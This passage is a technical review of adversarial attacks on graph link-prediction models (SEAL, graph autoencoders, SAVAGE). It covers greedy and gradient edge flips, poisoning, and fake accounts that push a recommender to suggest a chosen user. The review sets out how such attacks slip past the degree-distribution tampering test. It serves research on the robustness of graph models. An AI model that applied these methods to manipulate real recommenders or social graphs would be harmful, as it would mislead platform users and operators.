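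The faster method uses the heuristic that two nodes are more likely to be linked if they share neighbours. If SEAL predicts a link on the unmodified graph, the method tries only deleting edges among nodes within h hops of both x and y. If SEAL predicts no link, the method tries adding an edge from a node near x to the neighbourhood of y, or the reverse, and also tries adding two edges at once to make a node outside the subgraph a shared neighbour. On the neural network of the worm *C. elegans*, it was about ten times as fast as the greedy method.

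The shortcut assumes that shared neighbours make a link more likely, so it would shift the prediction in the wrong direction on a protein network where they make an interaction less likely. The greedy method does not rely on this assumption.

### A budget that grows with degree

The budget Δ for each target is the sum of the degrees of x and y. Lin and colleagues write it as |A − A′| ≤ Δ, where A and A′ are the adjacency matrices of the enclosing subgraph before and after the attack. They tied it to degree because they had observed that pairs of busy nodes are harder to attack. For a pair of average nodes it comes to:

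| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree | Budget for an average pair | Budget as a share of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAir (airline routes) | 332 | 2,126 | 12.81 | 26 | 1.2% |
| NS (co-authors in network science) | 1,589 | 2,742 | 3.45 | 7 | 0.3% |
| *C. elegans* (neurons) | 297 | 2,148 | 14.46 | 29 | 1.3% |
| PB (political blogs) | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.36 | 55 | 0.3% |

The attacker may make as many flips as the two nodes have edges, which is enough to delete all of them, even though the perturbation rates in the last column look small. Many targets get a larger budget than the average, because a node with many edges is an end of many links. Of the 359 USAir targets that Lin and colleagues grouped by summed degree, 78 had a sum of 90 or more, and 90 flips are 4.2% of that graph's edges.

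### The degree-distribution test

The attack must also satisfy an unnoticeability constraint. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), introduced it for attacks on node classification. They reasoned that nobody can check a large graph by eye, but that two networks with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart. The constraint therefore allows an altered graph only if its degree distribution is similar to the clean graph's.

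In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, a power law. The test fits the exponent α three times: to the clean graph's degrees, to the attacked graph's degrees and to the two lists pooled together. If a single exponent fits the pooled list almost as well as two separate exponents fit the two graphs, the attacked graph passes. The statistic is

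$$\Lambda=-2\,l(\text{pooled})+2\,\big[l(\text{clean})+l(\text{attacked})\big]$$

where l is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the fitted power law explains the degrees. The fit needs only one number from each graph. Take the n nodes whose degree is at least some minimum $d_{\min}$. Then

$$t=\frac1n\sum_i\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12},\qquad \alpha\approx 1+\frac1t$$

Suppose the attack leaves n unchanged, and write t for the clean graph and t′ for the attacked one. Treating the power law as continuous and starting at $d_{\min}-\frac12$, most terms of the likelihoods cancel and leave

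$$\Lambda=4n\,\log\frac{(t+t')/2}{\sqrt{t\,t'}}$$

This compares the ordinary average of t and t′ with their geometric mean. Λ is 0 when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. (The likelihood that Zügner and colleagues print has a plus sign where a power law needs a minus, so values computed from their formula would differ.)

An attacked graph passes if Λ is below 0.004. If the two degree lists were large, independent samples from the same power law, Λ would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It would then fall below 0.004 only 5% of the time. An ordinary significance test would flag the graph only if Λ exceeded 3.84, the 95th percentile.

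Zügner and colleagues deliberately chose a low threshold. They argued that someone looking for tampering would mind a missed attack more than a false alarm, and a stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Their threshold would reject 95% of pairs of independently drawn graphs. But an attacked graph is a copy of the clean graph with a few edges changed, so its Λ starts at 0 and has to rise to the threshold.

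For example, in a graph with n = 1,000 and t = 1, a target pair whose nodes have four edges each gives the attacker a budget of eight. The attacker adds edges from x to other nodes of degree four. The graph passes after seven additions, when Λ is 0.0033, but fails after the eighth, when Λ is 0.0041. The attacker can make room for the eighth by deleting an edge somewhere, because only the average t matters and the deletion lowers it. In a graph ten times as large with the same t, the eight additions would give a Λ of only 0.0004.

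The test also doesn't check which nodes the edges join, so any change that preserves every node's degree passes. *Structack* (2021), an attack on node classification, proposes testing clustering coefficients as well. A node's clustering coefficient measures how many of its neighbours are linked to one another.

Lin and colleagues define the constraint as a comparison with the original graph, but their printed algorithms compare each step with the graph from the step before. Under that test, the eighth edge in the example would pass, because each addition alone gives a Λ of about 0.0001 or less. Lin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the final graph satisfies the constraint, so a final check against the original graph may have caught such cases.

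### How often the attack worked

All the targets were pairs that SEAL had classified correctly on the clean graph. By default, each run used ten true links and ten absent pairs chosen at random, and the results are averages over five runs. The table gives the share of attacks that changed SEAL's answer within both constraints:

| Graph | Greedy, all nodes | Faster method, all nodes | Greedy, 50% of nodes | Greedy, 25% of nodes |
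|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAir | 96.3% | 98% | 91.3% | 66.3% |
| NS | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97.5% |
| *C. elegans* | 87.5% | 82% | 81.3% | 72.5% |
| PB | 82.5% | 78% | 79.3% | 69.9% |

With about 100 targets per graph, a success rate near 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the greedy method and the faster one differ clearly only on NS. In one example from NS, adding a single edge changed SEAL's prediction from "no link" to "link". Lin and colleagues also attacked the pairs that SEAL had classified most confidently. These were harder to change, but most of the average classification margins still ended up on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

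In the last two columns, the attacker controls a random half or quarter of the nodes. With only a quarter, the attack lost 30 points on USAir but only 2.5 on NS, where pairs have few edges and one well-placed addition can be enough. The greedy method requires the attacker to control only one end of each edge, so a controlled node can link to x without x's cooperation. That is realistic for blogs, since anyone can link to one, but less so for friendships, which the other person has to accept.

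Success on USAir fell steeply with degree, again with control of a quarter of the nodes:

| Summed degree of the target pair | Targets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 188 | 90.96% |
| 31 to 89 | 93 | 64.52% |
| 90 or more | 78 | 43.58% |

More than half of the attacks on the busiest pairs failed, even though the attacker had at least 90 flips for each pair. Busy airports probably share many neighbours, so each flip would change a smaller part of the evidence SEAL uses. The attacker also controlled only 83 of the 332 airports, which limited the number of useful edges it could flip. So the summed-degree budget didn't make up for the difficulty of high-degree targets, at least for an attacker with partial control.

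### Why the AUC falls to zero

SEAL's AUC was between 0.885 and 0.959 on the four clean graphs. After the greedy attack, it fell to 0.050 on USAir, 0.000 on NS, 0.133 on *C. elegans* and 0.207 on PB. On NS, SEAL scored every attacked absent pair higher than every attacked true link.

These scores cover only the 20 targets chosen in each run, not the whole test set. SEAL had classified all 20 correctly before the attack, so their clean AUC is 1 by construction. If every attack succeeds, all the true links fall below the decision threshold and all the absent pairs rise above it, so the AUC must be 0. The AUC therefore adds little information beyond the success rate.

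The effect on the whole test set would be much smaller. If the attack reversed SEAL's answers for 20 test pairs and left the other scores unchanged, the AUC would fall by at most about 0.07 on NS, which has 548 test pairs, and about 0.01 on PB, which has 3,342. The attack is a serious threat to the prediction for a particular pair, but its success there is little evidence of how well SEAL would predict the rest of an attacked graph.

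### Transfer to nine other predictors

Lin and colleagues then scored the attacked graphs with nine other predictors. They built these attacks with the faster method, against a version of SEAL that used only the distance labels. Eight of the nine are fixed formulas. Preferential attachment multiplies the degrees of x and y, and Adamic–Adar sums 1/log k over the shared neighbours, where k is a neighbour's degree. PageRank is the personalised, walk-based measure of closeness, and SimRank scores two nodes highly if their neighbours are similar. The ninth, the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, learns from enclosing subgraphs as SEAL does. Each cell gives the AUC on the clean graph and then on the attacked one:

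| Predictor | USAir | NS | *C. elegans* | PB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 0.967 → 0.002 | 0.987 → 0.000 | 0.872 → 0.233 | 0.940 → 0.277 |
| Common neighbours | 0.926 → 0.139 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.834 → 0.263 | 0.908 → 0.564 |
| Jaccard | 0.902 → 0.346 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.782 → 0.094 | 0.859 → 0.151 |
| Preferential attachment | 0.843 → 0.827 | 0.631 → 0.178 | 0.745 → 0.703 | 0.899 → 0.881 |
| Adamic–Adar | 0.943 → 0.591 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.849 → 0.187 | 0.913 → 0.510 |
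| Resource allocation | 0.947 → 0.246 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.853 → 0.152 | 0.916 → 0.400 |
| Katz | 0.910 → 0.780 | 0.934 → 0.000 | 0.849 → 0.300 | 0.919 → 0.590 |
| PageRank | 0.920 → 0.187 | 0.934 → 0.100 | 0.881 → 0.367 | 0.934 → 0.603 |
| SimRank | 0.790 → 0.083 | 0.935 → 0.170 | 0.751 → 0.190 | 0.766 → 0.082 |
| Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel | 0.960 → 0.517 | 0.982 → 0.467 | 0.880 → 0.508 | 0.929 → 0.500 |

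For the nine predictors other than SEAL, 24 of the 36 attacked scores are below 0.5. But the clean scores probably cover the ordinary test set, while the attacked scores cover the chosen targets. SEAL's clean AUC is between 0.872 and 0.987, whereas it would be 1 on targets that SEAL had classified correctly. The size of each drop is therefore probably not a fair measure of the damage.

Much of the transfer is also expected. The faster method works by removing or creating shared neighbours, and common neighbours, Jaccard, Adamic–Adar and resource allocation are all computed from shared neighbours. The same edges would distort those scores even if SEAL hadn't helped choose them. Lin and colleagues didn't compare their attack with one that adds shared neighbours at random, so it's unclear how much SEAL's guidance contributes. The results for the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel are more informative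 because the kernel method learns its own patterns. Its AUC fell to roughly 0.5 on every graph, which is no better than guessing but far from the reversal seen in SEAL.

Preferential attachment's performance barely changed on three of the four graphs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the method using only node degrees. An added edge raises the degree of x by one whether or not it creates a shared neighbour. On PB, where the average node has 27 edges, an extra edge at x raises the product of the degrees by about 4%. On NS, where a typical node has three, it raises the product by a third, which can easily change how the pairs rank. NS is also the graph on which preferential attachment performed worst before the attack, at 0.631.

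Adamic–Adar's attacked score on USAir looks odd in the table. Common neighbours gives every shared neighbour equal weight, while resource allocation and Adamic–Adar give less weight to neighbours of higher degree. Adamic–Adar's weights fall more slowly than resource allocation's, so one would expect its attacked score to lie between the other two, and on *C. elegans* and PB it does. On USAir it is 0.591, while the other two are 0.139 and 0.246.

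### Newer predictors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on SEAL. *A Hybrid TGN-SEAL Model for Dynamic Graph Link Prediction* (2026) combines it with a temporal graph network, a GNN for graphs whose edges have timestamps. *Can GNNs Learn Link Heuristics?* (2024) lists successors including WalkPool, SUREL and SIEG, and reports that methods of this type have outperformed other link predictors. However, recent attacks on single links have mostly targeted other models.

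*IGA-LWP* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in design, with a budget of half the summed degree of the target link's two nodes. It attacks a graph autoencoder with an attention mechanism that predicts link weights, such as the number of messages between two people. The attacker changes the weights of existing links without adding or deleting any, so every node keeps its degree and Λ stays at 0.

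In the local version of this attack, the attacker can alter only links that touch the target's nodes. The correlation between predicted and true weights for the targets fell from 0.52 to −0.12 on a network of messages between students, and from 0.79 to 0.56 on a co-author network. The altered weights also increased the errors of DeepWalk, node2vec and a GCN more than random changes did.

In a 2025 poisoning study, Li and colleagues attacked a variational graph autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution for each node instead of a single list of numbers. Their budget for one target link is 1–5% of all links in the graph. On their version of Cora, which has 5,429 links, that is at least 54 flips, compared with about eight for an average pair under the summed-degree rule. Over 20 attempts per setting, they hid a true link 40–50% of the time and faked an absent one 90–100% of the time.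 Random rewiring succeeded 10–15% of the time at hiding and 15–20% at faking. Lin and colleagues report a single success rate for both goals, so it is unclear from their results whether SEAL is also easier to attack by faking links than by hiding them.

Creating a shared neighbour is still a popular method of attack. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* (2025) links a new node to both nodes of an unconnected pair and samples its features from the surrounding nodes. A model trained on the altered graph learns to predict a link wherever such a node appears. The study describes graph autoencoders as common targets for testing attacks.

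Other recent work moves further from attacking a single pair in a fixed graph. *LiSA* (2025) injects a subgraph that misleads a link recommender into proposing edges to the attacker's victims. Li et al. (2025), in *Practicable Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, attacked three predictors for graphs that change over time. *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (2025) applies the method to defence, altering a graph before publication so that outsiders can't infer sensitive links. The protection weakened only slightly when the outsider scored pairs with a different formula from the one used to train the defence.

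None of these studies attacks WalkPool, SUREL or SIEG, so they don't show how often the greedy search would succeed against them. The search would have a similarly small set of edges to try, because those predictors also use the subgraph around each pair.

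## Following the gradient of a graph autoencoder

SEAL's labels come from counting hops and have no gradient, so Lin and colleagues had to rerun the model for every flip they considered. Finding flips is easier with a graph autoencoder, because an attacker can differentiate its output with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix in one calculation. *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (2018) used this gradient in its iterative gradient attack (IGA). Two later attacks apply gradients to link weights and to the training process.

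### How the autoencoder rebuilds a graph

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, encode the nodes with a two-layer GCN and rebuild the edges from inner products:

$$Z=\tilde A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde A X W_0)\,W_1,\qquad p_{uv}=\sigma(z_u^{\top}z_v)$$

X holds the node features, and W₀ and W₁ are learned weights. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Ã is the adjacency matrix with every node linked to itself and each entry divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. Row u of Z is the list $z_u$ for node u. The function σ turns an inner product into a probability, so 2 becomes 0.88 and −1 becomes 0.27.

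Training raises p for linked pairs and lowers it for the rest. Nearly all pairs have no link, so the loss usually multiplies the terms for true links by the number of absent entries in the matrix divided by the number of present ones. On Cora, with 2,708 nodes and 5,429 links, this weight is about 674.

In Kipf and Welling's tests on Cora, word features raised the autoencoder's AUC from 84.3%, close to DeepWalk's 83.1%, to 91.0%. IGA's three test graphs have no node features, so the autoencoder could use only the edges.

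### One round of the attack

IGA starts from an autoencoder trained on the clean graph and holds its weights fixed. It takes the loss on the target link alone,

$$\mathcal L_t=-w\,y\ln p_{uv}-(1-y)\ln(1-p_{uv})$$

where y is 1 if the link exists and w is the extra weight on true links. An attacker hiding a true link wants this loss to go up. IGA then computes the slope $g_{ij}=\partial\mathcal L_t/\partial A_{ij}$ for every entry of the matrix. On a Facebook graph of 4,039 users, that covers about 8.2 million possible edges. An undirected edge fills two entries, so IGA averages the two slopes.

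The slopes are easier to interpret in a simpler encoder, with one layer that adds up the vectors $h_w$ of a node's neighbours, so that $z_u=\sum_w A_{uw}h_w$. The slope of the inner product $z_u^{\top}z_v$ with respect to $A_{uw}$ is then $h_w^{\top}z_v$. Edges from $u$ to nodes whose vectors resemble $z_v$ therefore make the link between $u$ and $v$ look more likely. To hide that link, the attacker deletes those edges and connects $u$ to nodes whose vectors point away from $z_v$.

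In each round, IGA works through the entries from the largest absolute slope down. It adds an edge if the slope is positive and the edge is absent, and deletes one if the slope is negative and the edge is present. It skips the remaining entries, because an existing edge can't go above 1 and an absent one can't go below 0. After n flips, it recomputes the slopes on the altered graph, and it repeats this for K rounds.

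The global version may flip any edge in the graph. The restricted version may flip only edges attached to one endpoint of the target link, which is roughly what a user could do from their own account.

### An edge changes by a whole unit

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but an edge goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The error is easy to see in a layer that averages a node's own value with those of its neighbours. Suppose the average has n terms and a candidate neighbour's value differs from it by a gap of d. The slope for adding the edge is d/n, but the average actually moves by d/(n + 1). For deleting an edge, the slope has size d/n and the true change is d/(n − 1). So the gradient overstates additions and understates deletions:

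| Flip | Terms in the average | Gap d | Change the gradient predicts | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an edge at a quiet node | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Add an edge at a busier node | 5 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Delete an edge at a quiet node | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Going by the gradient, an attacker would prefer the first addition to the second, which is the wrong way round. The attacker would also rate the deletion no higher than the first addition, though it does three times as much. The errors shrink as n grows, so they matter most in sparse graphs. (Kipf and Welling's layer divides by both nodes' degrees, so the exact numbers would differ there.)

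Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, reduce this error by averaging gradients computed at several points between 0 and 1. For the first flip in the table, four evenly spaced points give 0.30, much closer to 0.33 than the single gradient. Doing this for every pair would take too much computation, so they use the ordinary gradient to shortlist pairs and resample only those. They also retrained one surrogate 500 times, starting from different random weights, and found that the gradient of a given edge varied enough for a weaker flip to sometimes look like the better one. The eigenvalue formula for DeepWalk estimates the effect of the whole flip without using gradients.

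The effect of one flip can also depend on another. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found pairs of edges on a citation graph where each flip alone moved the loss in one direction but both together moved it in the other. Their attack doesn't use gradients. It keeps a population of candidate sets of flips, recombines the best ones and mutates them at random. It lowered accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack. When the target was a single node, the search did worse than the gradient attack with one flip but better with two or more. With up to ten flips, the gradient attack failed on 16 nodes and the search on 2.

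Both studies concern node classification, but the argument about step size also applies to link prediction. IGA partly addresses the interaction problem by recomputing its gradients between rounds, but it still picks flips greedily, so it can miss a pair that works only in combination.

### How often IGA worked

The 2018 paper tested IGA on three graphs: NS (1,461 network scientists and 2,472 co-author links), Yeast (2,375 proteins and 11,693 interactions) and Facebook (4,039 users and 88,234 friendships). It capped the flips for each target at the target link's degree. *GraphAttacker* (2021), which presents an attack built on a generator network, lists IGA's results and adds Cora. It also lists DICE, a baseline without gradients that randomly cuts edges at the target's two nodes and randomly adds others. Each cell gives the success rate of IGA and then of DICE:

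| Graph | Graph autoencoder | DeepWalk | node2vec | IGA's average flips against the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 61.4% / 4.6% | 92.7% / 61.9% | 92.6% / 58.7% | 45.5 |
| NS | 56.2% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 49.8% | 71.4% / 44.4% | 8.0 |
| Yeast | 69.5% / 5.0% | 94.2% / 76.7% | 95.5% / 76.7% | 46.8 |
| Facebook | 55.8% / 1.3% | 97.7% / 95.1% | 94.1% / 89.5% | 135.0 |

The gradient clearly helps against the autoencoder, where random rewiring almost never works. The transfer results are less impressive than they look. On Facebook, IGA fooled DeepWalk on 97.7% of targets, but random rewiring fooled it on 95.1% with about as many flips, because DeepWalk is easy to disrupt by changing a node's own edges. The NS results are better evidence that IGA's choices transfer, since IGA beat DICE there by 27 points on both embedding methods.

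The 2018 paper also scored the altered graphs with common neighbours, resource allocation, the Katz index and a score based on short random walks. The autoencoder was the hardest predictor to fool, even though the attacker had its gradients. The journal version, *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack Via Iterative Gradient Attack* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2020), concludes that most deep models cannot escape the attack. That is a strong claim, given that the autoencoder withstood between 30% and 44% of the attempts.

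The attack also needs many flips on Facebook. An average user there has about 44 friends, so the 135 flips used to attack one friendship are about as many as the edges of three users combined. On Cora, the attack used 45.5 flips, far more than the roughly eight edges an average pair of nodes has, so that run probably used the looser limit of 5% of all edges that *GraphAttacker* sets for its own attack.

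IGA's budget has no unnoticeability constraint. *GraphAttacker*'s own method suggests how much such a constraint might weaken an attack. It fooled the autoencoder on 68.7% of Yeast targets with a budget alone and on 60.6% when the altered graph also had to pass the degree-distribution test. It usually did better when it could flip edges anywhere than when it could flip only those attached to the target's two nodes.

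### Changing weights instead of edges

IGA-LWP, the attack by Pu and colleagues on predicted link weights, avoids part of the step-size problem because weights can be changed by small amounts. Its surrogate, SEA, describes each node by its weights to all other nodes and by the number of neighbours it shares with each. The attack leaves every edge in place, so it can't change the shared-neighbour counts.

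IGA-LWP uses the squared difference between the true and predicted weight of the target link as its loss. In each round, it finds the existing link whose weight has the largest loss gradient and raises or lowers that weight by a fixed step, whichever increases the loss. The budget is half the summed degree of the target link's two nodes. It limits how many links change but not how much each weight changes, and the paper says only that the step is predefined, without giving its size.

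The step size matters because Pu and colleagues first convert each weight w to $e^{-1/w}$, which brings large weights close together. Ten messages between two students become 0.905, and 184 messages become 0.995. If the attack changes the converted weights, as its equations suggest, a step of 0.05 up from 0.905 is equivalent to raising the number of messages from 10 to about 22.

They attacked ten test links in each of ten runs on four networks. The last three columns give the correlation between true and predicted weights:

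| Network | Nodes | Links | Budget for an average pair | Clean | Global attack | Local attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm neurons | 296 | 2,137 | 14 links | 0.42 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Worm metabolism | 453 | 2,025 | 9 links | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| Network scientists | 575 | 1,028 | 4 links | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Student messages | 1,899 | 13,828 | 15 links | 0.52 | −0.22 | −0.12 |

Random changes of the same number and size had little effect when spread over the whole network. On the worm's neurons, for instance, they lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.41.

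In the network of scientists, unlike the others, the local attack did more damage than the global one, on both the correlation and the average error (0.109 against 0.106). A global attacker can make every change that a local attacker can, so a perfect global attack would never do worse. Pu and colleagues point out that the links with the largest gradients lie close to the target in this network, which explains why the two attacks did similar damage. But unless the local attack's lead is noise, the gradient must have led the global attacker to some poorer choices.

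IGA-LWP's attacks transferred to DeepWalk, node2vec and a GCN on all four networks. IGA-LWP also beat a baseline that changes links whose nodes share many neighbours. Pu and colleagues show these results in a chart without printed values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

### Differentiating through training

IGA's gradient assumes that the model's weights stay as they are, but under poisoning they depend on the flips. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) dealt with this for node classification by differentiating through the training run. The method treats the graph as a hyperparameter, meaning a setting chosen before training, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) explains. Each training step moves the weights θ by

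$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta_t;A)$$

where α is the learning rate. The weights after T steps are therefore a function of the adjacency matrix A, and the chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

$$\nabla^{\text{meta}}_A=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

IGA uses only the first term, so it misses the graph's effect on the trained weights. Suppose a model has one weight θ that starts at 0, a training loss of (θ − a)²/2, where a is one entry of the graph, and a learning rate of 0.5. Two steps of gradient descent bring θ to 0.75a. If the model's prediction is θ itself, the first term is zero, but raising a from 0 to 1 still raises the prediction by 0.75.

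Li and colleagues adapted this for their 2025 attack on the variational graph autoencoder. The attacker trains a surrogate on the clean graph and computes the loss on the target link in every epoch (one pass of training). The attacker then differentiates the sum of these losses with respect to the adjacency matrix and works down the list of gradient entries, adding and deleting links by IGA's rule. The sum is meant to capture the whole course of training. Unlike IGA, the printed algorithm computes its gradient only once. With a budget of 5% on Cora, the attacker picks about 270 flips from a single matrix without accounting for how they interact.

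Li and colleagues ran several older attacks at the same budgets as their own. The ranges cover nine settings, with 1%, 2.5% or 5% of all links in Cora, Citeseer or Pubmed:

| Attack | Hiding a true link | Faking an absent one |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 10–15% | 15–20% |
| IGA | 25–35% | 45–60% |
| DICE | 30–40% | 50–65% |
| The 2019 meta-gradient attack | 35–45% | 60–70% |
| Li and colleagues | 40–50% | 90–100% |

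Each setting has 20 targets, so one success changes the success rate by five percentage points. On Cora with a 1% budget, their attack hid two more links than the 2019 attack, which could easily be luck. Its advantage in faking links, seven more targets out of 20, is much less likely to be luck.

DICE did slightly better than IGA in this test, whereas in *GraphAttacker* it had almost no effect on an autoencoder. The tests used different models and budgets. Li and colleagues also retrained the model on the altered graph, which may have removed much of IGA's advantage, because its gradients don't account for retraining.

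Their table of graph statistics starts from 4,488 edges for Cora. That is exactly the number left when 5% of the 5,278 edges counted by Zhang and colleagues are set aside for validation and 10% for testing. A budget of 5% of all links is therefore about 6% of the edges that the model trains on. The attack mostly adds edges. With a 5% budget, the graph grew to 4,656 edges and the average path between nodes shortened from 6.79 steps to 6.42. With a 20% budget, the average path fell to 5.00 steps.

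### What each attacker knows and may change

All three attackers start with the complete graph. They differ in what they need beyond it and in how their budgets grow. The last row applies each rule to a graph of Pubmed's size, with 19,717 nodes and 44,338 links:

| | IGA | IGA-LWP | Meta-learning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the gradient | The trained autoencoder | The trained SEA model | The attacker's own surrogate |
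| Other knowledge | Whether the target link exists | The target link's true weight | Node features, and roughly when the operator trains |
| Permitted change | Edge flips | Weights of existing links | Edge flips |
| Budget for one target | The target link's degree | Half the summed degree of its two nodes | 1–5% of all links |
| Allowance for an average pair | About 9 flips | 4 or 5 weights | 443 to 2,216 flips |

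The meta-learning attacker doesn't know the target model's layers or settings, and so seems the least informed. But in the experiments the surrogate and the target were both variational graph autoencoders, so the success rates don't measure how well the attack works when the attacker guesses the wrong kind of model. The attacker also has by far the largest perturbation budget. On Pubmed, 443 flips hid the target link in 40% of attempts, and five times as many flips hid it in 50%.

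The restricted versions of IGA and IGA-LWP limit the attacker's changes but not their knowledge of the graph. A user who can edit only their own friendships would still need a model trained on everyone's friendships to work out which ones to change.

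## Attacks through accounts the attacker controls

Most attacks on SEAL and on graph autoencoders flip edges between existing nodes. In a social network, those edges connect other people's accounts, and opening new accounts is much easier than changing them. *Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Trappolini, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) introduced SAVAGE, an attack that tries to use as few new accounts as possible.

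In the paper's scenario, a user s wants to appear among the accounts that an influencer t is suggested to follow. The graph is directed, and an edge from a to b means that a follows b. The attacker controls s, possibly other existing accounts, and a pool of new ones, which the paper calls vicious nodes. The attacker can make these accounts follow or unfollow anyone, but can't change whom other accounts follow.

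The target model is a trained two-layer GNN, and the attacker knows all its parameters. As Trappolini and colleagues define it, the GNN builds a node's representation from the nodes it follows. The attack therefore changes s's representation but not t's. A new account can affect s only if s follows it or follows another controlled account that follows it. The attacker then chooses whom the new account follows, and those choices affect s through it.

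### The price of an extra account

Most attackers in this literature get a budget and spend all of it. SAVAGE instead charges for what the attacker uses, by minimising

$$\mathcal L(P)=-\log f(t,s;P)+\beta\,\lVert A_s-\tilde A_s\rVert_1+\gamma\,\lVert v^{\text{new}}\rVert_1$$

P is the matrix of changes, and f is the predicted probability that t follows s after those changes. The second term counts the altered edges around s, and the third counts the new accounts in use. An extra account is worth using only if it multiplies the predicted probability by at least $e^{\gamma}$, not counting the penalty for its edges. Trappolini and colleagues set γ to 0.8 on four of their seven graphs, which requires a factor of 2.2, and to 0.03 on another, which requires a factor of only 1.03.

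As written, these penalties would rule out most of the reported attacks. If the predictor initially gives the target link a 4% probability, the first term is 3.2, and even a perfect attack can reduce it by no more than the penalty for four accounts without edges. Yet on the Twitter graph, with γ at 0.8, SAVAGE used 58 accounts on average. Either the code scales the penalties down or the search stops well short of the minimum.

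### Searching with partial edges

Each entry of P is +1 to add an edge, −1 to delete one, or 0 to leave the pair alone. Gradient descent needs continuous values, so SAVAGE replaces each entry with the hyperbolic tangent of an unrestricted number, which keeps the entry between −1 and 1. It adjusts all the entries together, then rounds those of at least 0.5 to +1, those of −0.5 or less to −1, and the rest to 0.

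The attack then adds P to the adjacency matrix and converts every result to 0 or 1. An entry of 0.7 in P creates an edge where none exists and has no effect where one already does.

This search doesn't commit to flips a few at a time, as IGA does, but rounding introduces an error. Ten entries at 0.45 together count as 4.5 edges during the search, then all round to zero. The method also needs the full adjacency matrix in memory, and Trappolini and colleagues reduced their larger graphs to about 10,000 nodes.

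### How many accounts it took

They drew pairs at random in which neither node was within two hops of the other and the model predicted no link. An attack succeeded if it raised the predicted probability above 0.6. The table gives success rates, with the average number of new accounts in brackets. The last column is an adapted version of IGA that always uses its whole pool:

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | SAVAGE | SAVAGE without penalties | Adapted IGA |
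|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 7,500 | 725,200 | 75% (58) | 95% (95) | 60% (100) |
| GPlus (social network) | 6,900 | 2,800,000 | 80% (36) | 93% (47) | 23% (50) |
| Wiki (votes between users) | 7,000 | 103,700 | 100% (14) | 100% (30) | 40% (50) |
| Cora | 2,500 | 5,200 | 83% (48) | 83% (60) | 80% (80) |
| Arxiv (citations) | 10,700 | 46,600 | 80% (36) | 95% (45) | 70% (50) |
| Citation2 (citations) | 10,100 | 15,400 | 85% (13) | 85% (38) | 90% (50) |
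| Synthetic | 5,500 | 54,700 | 100% (14) | 100% (29) | 90% (50) |

Random changes never succeeded more than 15% of the time. The penalties reduce the number of accounts used on every graph, but they also lower the success rate on Twitter and Arxiv. With 20 pairs per graph, SAVAGE's 15-point lead over IGA on Twitter amounts to three pairs. The success rates on GPlus and Cora, however, fit 30 pairs better than 20. SAVAGE's results on Synthetic are almost identical to its results on Wiki, and IGA's exactly match its results on Citation2, which suggests a copying error in the Synthetic row.

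On Cora, the attacker uses 48 accounts, or 1.9% of the graph's nodes, to get one recommendation to one person. A probability above 0.6 doesn't guarantee that recommendation, because the predictor may score many other accounts higher and t sees only the top of the list. Random victims are also probably easier to attack than influencers, since half the accounts on Wiki have two links or fewer and Lin and colleagues found that pairs with many links were harder to attack.

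Most choices of features for the new accounts worked well. On the Synthetic graph, copying features from real nodes, drawing them at random or setting them near zero gave success rates of 90% to 100% with 14 to 17 accounts. Only setting every feature near one was clearly worse, with a 75% success rate using 43 accounts.

### Transfer to similarity formulas

To test transfer, Trappolini and colleagues scored the same pairs with eight fixed formulas before and after the attack. Instead of success rates, they report the average factor by which each score rose:

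| Formula | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Katz | 300,000 times |
| Jaccard | 93 times |
| Common neighbours | 70 times |
| Adamic–Adar | 61 times |
| SimRank | 20 times |
| Preferential attachment | 3.4 times |
| Resource allocation | 2.9 times |
| PageRank | 1.2 times |

The figure for Katz is less dramatic than it looks because the score starts near zero. At the typical discount of 0.0005 per step, replacing a single four-step walk with a two-step one multiplies the score by four million, but the pair may still rank far below t's real acquaintances and not enter anyone's list.

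In the journal version, Trappolini, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) describe SAVAGE as successful against predictors unknown at the time of the attack. The scores did rise in the attacker's favour, but the rises don't show how often a recommender using those formulas would have suggested s, or whether s could have done as well by just following the accounts that t follows.

### Counting accounts and counting edges

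Ten new edges cost the same under an edge budget whether they come from one account or from ten. Under an account budget, the second plan costs ten times as much. SAVAGE charges for both, so its penalty falls in between:

| Plan | Edges | New accounts | SAVAGE's penalty with β = γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
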